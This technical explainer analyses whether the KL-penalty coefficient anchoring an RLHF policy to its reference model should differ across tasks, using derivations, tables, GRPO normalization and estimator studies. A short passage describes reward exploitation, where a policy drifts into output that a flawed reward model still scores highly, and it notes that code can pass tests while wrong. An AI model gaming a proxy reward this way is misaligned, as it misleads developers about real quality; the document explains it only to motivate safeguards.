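# Should the strength of the anchor to the reference model depend on the task?

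## The reference model and the penalty for moving away from it

Developers build a chat or reasoning model in stages. They train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, usually fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it further on some signal of quality. This last stage can change the model a great deal, sometimes for the worse. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage, called the reference model, and penalize the model in training for moving away from it. The model in training is called the policy, a reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks actions. Here, the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The penalty acts as an anchor, and a single coefficient, β, usually sets its strength for every task, from arithmetic to poetry. The dispute is over whether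 β should vary by task.

Reinforcement learning on a language model runs in a loop. The training program draws a prompt, the policy generates one or more responses, a reward function scores each response, and an update to the network's weights makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy then generates the next responses. The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that the designers want but cannot measure directly for so many responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran this loop for 2 million responses on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their penalty for moving away from the reference model came from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues.

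### The objective and its solution

With the anchor in place, training seeks the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a complete response, and $r(x,y)$ is its proxy reward. The policy gives the response probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is itself an average over the policy's own responses:

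$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model have the same distribution, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the reference model would rarely give. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, so β is the extra reward needed to offset one more nat.

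The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^{*}$ gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective for a single prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when the policy equals $\pi^{*}$.

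Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. In this reading, the anchor helps to define the target, so changing β changes the target itself and not just how quickly training reaches it. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, as the deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states explicitly. The reward and β enter the formula only as a quotient, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This is one way a single β can hold some tasks closer to the reference model than others.

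A small calculation gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose the reference model solves a certain mathematics problem one time in ten, and a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and renormalizing gives these optimal policies:

| β | Chance of a correct answer | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
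|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

Actual training only approaches such optima. In an experiment with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained policies and the estimated optimum at the same KL divergence, though longer training largely closed it. Training also cannot set a network's distribution for each prompt separately, because the same parameters shape its responses to many prompts, as Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An update for one prompt therefore also shifts the distributions for others.

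### What the anchor is for

Developers give three reasons for paying this price, and a task may call for one of them without the rest.

One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's outputs within the range that the reward model can score reliably. A reward model is a network trained on a limited range of text to predict human ratings, and its scores may mean little outside that range. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, included the penalty partly so that the policy would not produce summaries too different from those the reward model had seen in training. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the danger that the policy will drift into gibberish that the reward model still rates highly. This is reward exploitation, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays flat or falls.

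The anchor also preserves fluency and variety. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, even with a perfect reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a few if there are ties. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when a person wants only the best output, as with a translation, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the experimenters relied on the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic, so the penalty was part of the task definition.

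However, the penalty only partly protects variety. The KL divergence averages over the policy's own responses, so it increases only a little when the policy stops producing some of the reference model's responses. If a policy drops half of the reference model's probability mass and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats.

Staying near the reference model should also preserve the abilities that the current training does not exercise, of which there are usually many. This reason for the anchor has weaker support from the start, because the objective measures distance only on training prompts. It protects behavior elsewhere only to the extent that the shared weights carry the restraint over. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports a per-token KL penalty to limit overoptimization of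 the reward model. It also reports mixing in gradients from the original pretraining text to repair losses on public language benchmarks, which the penalty evidently did not prevent.

### A price or a budget

Instead of penalizing distance from the reference model, a designer can set a KL budget, maximizing expected reward subject to an average KL divergence of at most ε nats. Wang and colleagues note that the penalized objective is the Lagrangian form of this capped one, and the correspondence holds in both directions. Suppose the best policy under a penalty coefficient β lies at distance ε. No other policy within ε can have a higher expected reward, because it would then also beat the best policy on the penalized objective. Conversely, for any budget tight enough to bind, some positive β leads to the same policy. If the budget exceeds the distance the policy would move without a penalty,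 β is zero. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves the same two-way correspondence for a related KL constraint, including the case where β is zero.

The table above shows which β matches which limit on divergence from the reference model for that problem. For example, a β of 0.25 per nat and a limit of 1.58 nats produce the same policy. The matching values would differ on another problem, so using the same β for every task is not equivalent to using the same limit for every task, even though either control could reproduce the other on any single task. A limit on the average divergence over all prompts corresponds to a single β, while separate limits for mathematics and poetry would generally need two.

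Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. For summarization they fixed β, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Each of the four tasks thus had its own setting, but each run trained a separate policy, so a loose anchor on one task could not harm another.

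### Learned rewards and checked rewards

A reward model learns from people's choices of the best of two or more responses to a prompt. It gives each response a score, and a larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons of summaries. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, which limits how well any score fitted to those labels can match the researchers' judgment.

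A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the correct one or the program passes its tests. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the simplest version, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Because the check is not trained on a limited range of text, the first reason for an anchor is much weaker. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models and reports that developers of reasoning models have often dropped the penalty. The check is still a proxy, since a program can pass the supplied tests and be wrong. Training can also collapse the model onto a few responses or damage its other abilities as easily with an accurate reward as with a flawed one.

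### Where β enters the training algorithms

Ziegler and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, and included the penalty in the reward. The reward for each response was $r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and its average is the objective above. Later implementations apply the penalty token by token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that these per-token penalties add up over a response and so may discourage long responses.

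*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the second network that PPO uses to estimate how well a response is likely to do. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The KL term is added directly to the loss, with β = 0.04 in those experiments, so the normalization rescales the rewards but not the KL term.

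Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for $\pi^{*}$ for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. One can then train the policy directly on pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, by minimizing the average of

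$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. No separate KL penalty appears, and β acts as a conversion rate between preference and movement. Suppose people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ 88% of the time. The expression in the large brackets must then equal about 2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 4 nats if β is 0.5 and by 20 if β is 0.1.

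Values of β from different papers are not always comparable. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the KL term by β, so its β ranges from 0 to 1.

### A different limit with a similar name

Much of the literature also uses "KL constraint" or "trust region" for a limit on how far the policy moves from its own recent version, rather than from the starting model. PPO generates a batch of responses and then makes several updates on it. If those updates change the policy too much, the batch no longer shows reliably how to improve it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore limited the incentive to move the policy away from the version that generated the batch. Their preferred method, clipping, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about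 20% in the direction that improves the training objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the normalized score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

This is a sampler trust region. It restricts how far the policy can move in each step, but the old policy is replaced with every batch, so many permitted steps can add up to a large change. The anchor restricts the policy's total distance from its starting point. GRPO's standard formula includes both, with clipping against the recent sampler and a β-weighted penalty for moving away from the reference model.

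The penalty for moving away from the reference model is easy to confuse with the penalty for moving away from the sampler, the policy that generated the data, so evidence about one can be mistaken for evidence about the other. Schulman and colleagues' β penalized distance from the sampler, so their remark that "it is hard to choose a single value of β" that works across problems is not about the anchor to the reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without its KL term, but those experiments trained models from scratch, with no reference model, and the term measured distance from the sampler. The result supports a trust region around the sampler but doesn't show whether the anchor is useful. Some methods fall between the two. An iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the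 start of each round, and the more often this is done, the more the anchor behaves like a limit on step size.

The literature offers four approaches to setting the anchor's strength. The first uses one setting for every task, either a penalty coefficient or a limit on divergence from the reference model. The second sets the strength by domain, so that mathematics with an answer checker and open-ended writing with a reward model can have different coefficients. The third sets it for each example, so that it can differ between two prompts or preference pairs from the same domain. The fourth removes the anchor by setting β to zero and relies instead on the reward, the sampler trust region and other safeguards.

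## Why one coefficient holds some tasks more tightly than others

A constant β sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence, but not how far the policy moves from the reference model. That distance depends mostly on how much the rewards vary among the responses that the reference model already produces. If every response to a prompt gets the same score, the best policy for that prompt is the reference model, whatever β is. If the scores differ widely, shifting a little probability toward the better responses gains a lot of reward, so the best policy moves further despite the penalty.

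### The small-change approximation

Let λ stand for 1/β, so that λ = 0 gives the reference model itself and larger values mean a weaker anchor. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$, and its KL divergence from the reference model equals λ times its average reward, minus $\log Z$. The first derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to λ is the average reward under the optimal policy, and the second derivative is the variance of that reward (the average squared distance from its mean). Hence

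$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]=\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r).$$

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the second identity for bounded rewards. Both identities are exact, but the variance in them belongs to the optimal policy and changes with λ. While the policy stays close to the reference model, that variance stays close to the variance under the reference model. Treating it as constant and integrating from 0 to 1/β gives

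$$\text{reward gain}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)}{2\beta^{2}}.$$

Halving β therefore doubles the gain and quadruples the distance. If the standard deviation σ of the scores is five times as large on one task as on another, the policy moves about 25 times as far on the first task at the same β. To move the policy ε nats from the reference model on a task, a designer needs a β of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Moving it equally far on every task would require setting β in proportion to σ.

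Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same leading term for the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the optimal policy. They show that the term is exact when rewards are normally distributed, which is a reasonable first approximation for reward-model scores. It is also exact in the usual direction, because the optimal policy's rewards then have the same distribution shifted up by σ²/β. For pass/fail rewards, they also present the term as a lower bound, but that is not true in general. At a 50% success rate and β = 0.5, the divergence they bound is 0.434 nats, below the claimed bound of 0.5.

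### Hard, middling and easy problems

With pass/fail rewards no approximation is necessary. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives closed formulas. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p$, the optimal policy succeeds with probability

$$\mu=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}},\qquad\text{at a distance of}\qquad \mu\log\frac{\mu}{p}+(1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}\ \text{ nats.}$$

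At β = 0.5 these give:

| Success rate of the reference model | Success rate of the optimal policy | KL divergence (nats) | Small-change approximation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 45% | 0.408 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.328 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 0.061 | 0.180 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.020 |

One coefficient thus produces distances that differ by a factor of nearly 70. The approximation gets the broad pattern right but is crude at this β. It gives the same distance for starting success rates of 1% and 99%, which have the same variance, while the true distances differ by a factor of 13. As the policy improves, the variance grows on a hard problem, because successes become less rare, and shrinks on an easy one. At β = 0.5, the policy therefore moves furthest from a starting success rate of about 20%, rather than 50%, where the variance peaks. With a much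 stronger anchor, the policy barely moves and the approximation is good. At β = 5 and a starting success rate of 50%, it is off by less than 1%.

The small distances at the two ends of the table have different causes. On the 99% problem there is almost nothing left to gain. Conditioning the reference model on success gives a policy that always succeeds and moves it exactly $-\log p$, which is only 0.01 nats here. The optimal policy can't move further than that for any β. On the 1% problem the same limit is 4.6 nats and the anchor keeps the policy at 0.077, so β prevents a large improvement there but not on the 99% problem.

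Dymetman proposes choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. For a 90% target, β must be 0.45 if the reference model succeeds half the time and 0.23 if it succeeds one time in ten. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, β must be about 0.15, and the policy must move 3.8 nats from the reference model, compared with 0.37 when the reference model succeeds half the time. These numbers apply to a policy that can represent any distribution. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal mix of correct responses, and Dymetman argues that a weak anchor then makes it concentrate on a few of them. In a toy model with nine valid three-token sequences and a policy too simple to represent the optimum, a β of 0.1 put 97% of the probability on a single sequence. Such a policy is further from the reference model than the ideal policy with the same success rate.

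A constant β may still be the most efficient way to divide a total KL budget among tasks, because it penalizes each unit of KL equally on all of them.

### Reward scale and normalization

Multiplying the rewards by c divides the effective β by c, while adding a constant to every reward has no effect. A checker that awards +1 and −1 therefore halves the effective β compared with one that awards 1 and 0, even though both carry the same information. When training changes the model only slightly, halving β quadruples the distance from the reference model. The scale of a learned reward is even harder to see, since it depends on how sharply the training comparisons separated good responses from bad ones.

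GRPO's normalization divides the rewards on each prompt, measured from the group's mean $\bar r$, by the group's standard deviation σ but leaves the KL term unscaled. Leaving aside the details of sampling, an update on one prompt follows the gradient of

$$\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\;=\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[(r-\bar r)-\beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

The bracket on the right is the ordinary objective with βσ in place of β. For pass/fail rewards, σ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the current policy's success rate on the prompt. The effective coefficient is therefore 0.5β at a 50% success rate and about 0.1β at 1% or 99%. So even when a GRPO run is configured with a single β, the strength of the anchor varies from prompt to prompt with the success rate.

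Dividing by σ matches the rule derived above for equal distances, which makes the coefficient proportional to the standard deviation. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, show that with rewards standardized this way, the leading term of the divergence is 1/(2β²) at every success rate. When successes are rare, however, the leading term approximates the divergence poorly. With β = 0.5 again and rewards standardized by the reference model's own σ, the optimal policy moves 0.6 nats on the 50% problem and 4.6 nats on the 1% problem, where it reaches near-certain success. The 1% problem moved only 0.077 nats without normalization, so normalization removes almost all of the tight anchor on that problem.

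Real GRPO runs differ somewhat from this, because the algorithm re-estimates σ from a small group at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the process as a recursion and proves that, under mild assumptions, the success rate settles at a fixed point above the reference model's. Group size also affects how low the effective coefficient can go. One success among eight responses gives a σ of 0.33, so in a group of eight the coefficient never falls to a tenth of β. One success among 64 gives a σ of 0.12.

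If all the responses fail, or all succeed, the normalized rewards are zero and only the KL term acts on that prompt, pulling the policy back toward the reference model. For a problem with a 1% success rate, a group of eight is all failures 92% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would all fail or all succeed. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the weight of reward relative to KL is the same on every prompt. On the same problems, Bay and Yearick find that dividing by σ raises the share of the gradient that comes from extremely easy or hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. They leave the KL term out of their analysis, but a larger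 reward gradient against an unchanged penalty amounts to a weaker anchor on those prompts.

Dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch would avoid the differences between prompts. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares the two schemes and points out that only the per-prompt version adapts the factor to each prompt. The batch-wide version still rescales β, by an amount that changes as the policy improves.

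Moving the penalty into the reward before normalizing causes a different problem. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this changes the objective whenever the KL penalty varies within a group. The extreme case is a unanimous group, where only the penalties differ between responses. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels β, so a coefficient of 0.001 has the same effect as a coefficient of 1.

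It is less clear how much these choices affect final accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed GRPO's normalization one step at a time on a one-billion-parameter model learning grade-school mathematics. After 80 training steps, the differences in accuracy were about as large as the spread between two random seeds. That is a short run, and comparing accuracy doesn't show how far each policy had moved.

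### Long responses

The KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's distributions over whole responses is the sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions at each position, averaged over the policy's own responses. If the policy drifts by 0.001 nats per token, a 200-token answer accumulates 0.2 nats and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning accumulates 10 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.5. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the second penalty is half that reward.

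If the implementation instead averages the penalty over tokens but not the reward, both responses receive a penalty of 0.00005. Averaging is the same as dividing β by the length of the response, so it loosens the anchor most on tasks that need long answers. It also encourages padding, because adding tokens on which the two models agree lowers a response's average divergence. Summing, by contrast, favors short responses. GRPO's original formula averages the reward term and the KL term over the same tokens, which preserves their relative weights but gives each token of a long response less weight in the update.

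Response length also affects how to interpret reported distances. In the pass/fail example, the ideal policy moves 0.328 nats in total from a 50% pass rate, whether the answers have ten tokens or ten thousand. That is 0.03 nats per token for the ten-token answers and 0.00003 for the ten-thousand-token answers. In practice, long responses tend to drift further in total because updates also disturb many tokens that don't affect correctness.

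### Estimating the divergence, and where the estimate goes

Training programs cannot compute the divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from the sampled ones. Write δ for the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The common estimates are

$$k_1=-\log\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta.$$

For a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model, k1, k2 and k3 are 0.69, 0.24 and 0.19. Swapping the two probabilities gives −0.69, 0.24 and 0.31. k1 is correct on average over many samples, but it is noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* stresses that it can also be negative, although the true divergence cannot. k3 is never negative, is also correct on average, and is usually less noisy than k1 when the two models are close. k2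 is slightly off on average.

Those properties describe the estimates as measurements, but training uses their gradients, and the estimates rank differently when judged by their gradients. A program can put the estimate in the reward, where it acts as a fixed number that raises or lowers a response's reward, or put it in the loss and differentiate it directly. The true divergence depends on the policy through both the probabilities inside the logarithm and which responses the policy samples. Differentiating an estimate captures only the dependence through the probabilities inside the logarithm.

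*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that with k1 in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient and what remains averages to zero. The program therefore applies no anchor at any β, even though it prints a sensible KL value. With k1 in the reward, the gradient is correct. The supposedly biased k2 also gives the correct gradient when it goes in the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are equivalent as long as the current policy generates the samples.

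GRPO puts k3 in the loss. The gradient then weights each token by 1 − δ, where δ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The correct weight is −log δ. The two nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference model. But for a token that the policy has made 100 times more probable, the correct weight is 4.6 and k3 gives 0.99, and k3 can never give more than 1. For a token made 100 times less probable, the correct weight is −4.6 and k3 gives −99. For the same β, k3 therefore puts too little restraint on the tokens that training has promoted most.

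Tang and Munos find that, for a single token, k3 in the loss penalizes the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The optimal policy under that penalty is $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(c-r)$, where r is the reward and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. For a one-token answer with β = 0.5 and no normalization, a 50% success rate rises to 81%, compared with 88% under the usual $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while a 1% success rate rises to 51%, compared with 6.9%. The reverse divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so multiplying the probability of a response that the reference model almost never gives adds little to the penalty. Switching estimators can therefore tighten the anchor on one problem and loosen it greatly on another.

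This clean interpretation does not extend to longer responses. Tang and Munos show that differentiating the penalty token by token leaves out how an early token leads to later divergence, and that with k3 the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. Samples from an older version of the policy add another error. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that GRPO's KL term lacks the reweighting that such samples need.

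### What the choice of estimator does in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of these arrangements on language models. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards. The models generated five responses of at most 1,024 tokens to each prompt, and β was set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The researchers did not divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes one of the confounders above. They evaluated the models on two mathematics test sets and, outside the training domain, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

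| Arrangement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, with lower scores |

The comparison between the two stable arrangements matters most because k3 in the loss is GRPO's default. At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward instead raised Qwen's average scores by a relative 6.2% on the mathematics tests and 19.1% on the science questions. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.9%) than in science (3.7%). Both models improved in both subjects, but the results do not establish that a correct gradient helps more outside the training domain than within it.

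It is also unclear why k1 did better. Shah and colleagues compared the two arrangements at equal β, not at equal distance from the reference model. Raising β lowered scores in both, and the policies trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model by reverse divergence, the only distance measure plotted. Some of k3's disadvantage could therefore come from a stronger anchor in practice. But those policies' outputs also stayed more random, and Shah and colleagues conclude that neither measurement directly explains the gap. Comparing runs at equal measured distance would settle the question.

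Two further experiments show that how much the anchor helps depends on the training setup. Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, using fresh samples, and the run with no KL penalty did best. When they trained the same model on arithmetic puzzles with samples from policies several updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a β of only 0.005 stabilized them in either of the two sound arrangements.

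### Reading a published coefficient

A value of β means little without these details. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402*, from the documentation for its training service, calls 0.05 a moderate penalty and 0.1 or more a strong one. Its code applies the penalty through the advantage (the reward relative to the group's average) and deliberately doesn't divide by the standard deviation, σ. GRPO does divide by σ. In a GRPO run with pass/fail rewards and a β of 0.04, this lowers the effective coefficient to 0.012 on a problem with a 10% success rate, about a quarter of the tutorial's 0.05, even though the two nominal values are close. On a problem that the policy always fails, GRPO's reward term vanishes and its penalty remains. GRPO also applies its penalty as k3 in the loss, while the tutorial uses k1 in the reward, and the effect of this difference grows as the policy drifts.

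DeepSeek-V3.2 reports that different domains do best with different penalties, but this does not by itself show that the domains need different amounts of restraint. A penalty tuned by trial and error also compensates for reward scale, success rate and response length. For the same reason, β values from different papers cannot be compared directly. Readers can instead compare the KL divergence that each policy reached, if the papers report it summed over whole responses and broken down by task.

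## The case for one setting across all tasks

With a single β, the policy moves much further from the reference model on some prompts than on others. Defenders of a single β argue that this is efficient. If the designers trust the reward equally on every prompt and consider a nat of KL divergence equally harmful on every prompt, they want the highest average reward for a given average KL divergence. The policy that achieves this has the same β on every prompt.

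### Why the best allocation has one price

For a single prompt, let R(k) be the highest expected reward available within k nats of the reference model. The optimal policies trace out this curve as λ = 1/β grows. By the two identities given earlier, a small increase in λ raises the expected reward in proportion to the variance of the reward, and raises the divergence by λ times as much. Hence

$$\frac{dR}{dk}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}=\frac{1}{\lambda}=\beta.$$

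β is the extra reward per nat at the policy's current distance from the reference model. Moving further requires a smaller β, so each further nat yields less reward than the one before.

Suppose an extra nat of divergence would yield 0.7 of reward on one prompt and 0.4 on another. Moving 0.01 nats from the second prompt to the first loses about 0.004 of reward on the second and gains about 0.007 on the first. Total reward rises while total divergence stays the same, so the original allocation was not the best one. The same kind of trade is available whenever two prompts have different values of β. Once the values are equal, any transfer lowers total reward, because removing nats from one prompt loses more than β per nat and adding them to another gains less than β per nat. This holds even if some prompts appear more often in training, because frequency multiplies their reward and divergence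 equally.

In the pass/fail problems from the previous section, the reference model might get one prompt right half the time and another right 1% of the time. With a β of 0.5 on both, the KL divergence from the reference model totals 0.405 nats. A designer could instead give each prompt half of that total.

| | One β for both | Equal distance for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nats spent on the 50% prompt | 0.328 | 0.202 |
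| Nats spent on the 1% prompt | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Success on the 50% prompt | 88.1% | 80.7% |
| Success on the 1% prompt | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| Summed success | 0.950 | 0.930 |

Under the equal split, an extra nat would yield 0.70 on the 50% prompt and only 0.38 on the 1% prompt. Moving nats from the 1% prompt to the 50% prompt raises the total until an extra nat yields 0.5 on either, which is the allocation in the first column. The same penalty strength can therefore let the policy drift further from the reference model on some prompts than on others, and this unequal drift is not a defect in itself.

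The advantage here is modest, since an equal split loses about 5% of the improvement over the reference model's summed success of 0.51. The loss is larger when one prompt can use little of its share. If the second prompt starts at 99% success instead of 1%, it can use only 0.01 nats before the policy always succeeds on it, and an equal split loses a quarter of the improvement.

Using the same β for every task can also favor the harder prompt. At β = 0.15, the policy moves 0.68 nats on the 50% prompt, which is then almost solved, and 3.74 nats on the 1% prompt, whose success rate reaches 89%. A designer dividing a large KL budget between the two prompts would give most of it to the harder one.

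The same result is standard in reinforcement learning for control problems such as moving a robot arm, where the state of the system takes the place of the prompt. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) limits the KL divergence averaged over states and obtains one price for all of them. In the notation used here, the price for an average budget of ε nats is the β that minimizes

$$\beta\varepsilon+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log Z(x)\big],\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

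The slope of this function is ε minus the average divergence at that β, so the minimum lies where the average divergence equals ε. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020) instead limits the divergence separately at each state and has to solve for a separate β at each one. Much of the control literature measures distance from the previous policy rather than from a frozen reference model, but the algebra is the same for any fixed distribution.

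The proof assumes that the policy can be set independently for each prompt. A real network does not allow this, but a slightly weaker conclusion still holds. Suppose that training finds the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times average divergence, among all those the network can represent. No other policy in that set can then have a higher average reward at the same average divergence, so coefficients that vary by domain could at best match it. They could still help in practice if they made the optimum easier to reach, since real training stops short of it.

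### The practical case

Each additional coefficient needs tuning, and training runs take a lot of compute. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on five domains. Reaching the checkpoint they chose took about 36 hours on 64 GPUs, or some 2,300 GPU-hours. Trying two alternative coefficients in each domain, one domain at a time, would add ten runs of that length and still miss any interactions between domains. Training software also tends to accept only a single value. Thinking Machines Lab's training service takes one KL coefficient, which is zero by default, and its documentation recommends starting at 0.05 and adjusting based on the reward curves.

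A fixed coefficient also keeps the objective the same when researchers compare two runs that differ in, say, their training data. However, Ziegler and colleagues varied β to make comparisons too, so that they could compare runs at equal distances from the reference model. Still, Lambert reports that developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed β or to none, that the open-instruct training code uses 0.05, and that the TRL library has deleted its adaptive controller. These choices are better evidence that a fixed β is convenient than that it performs well.

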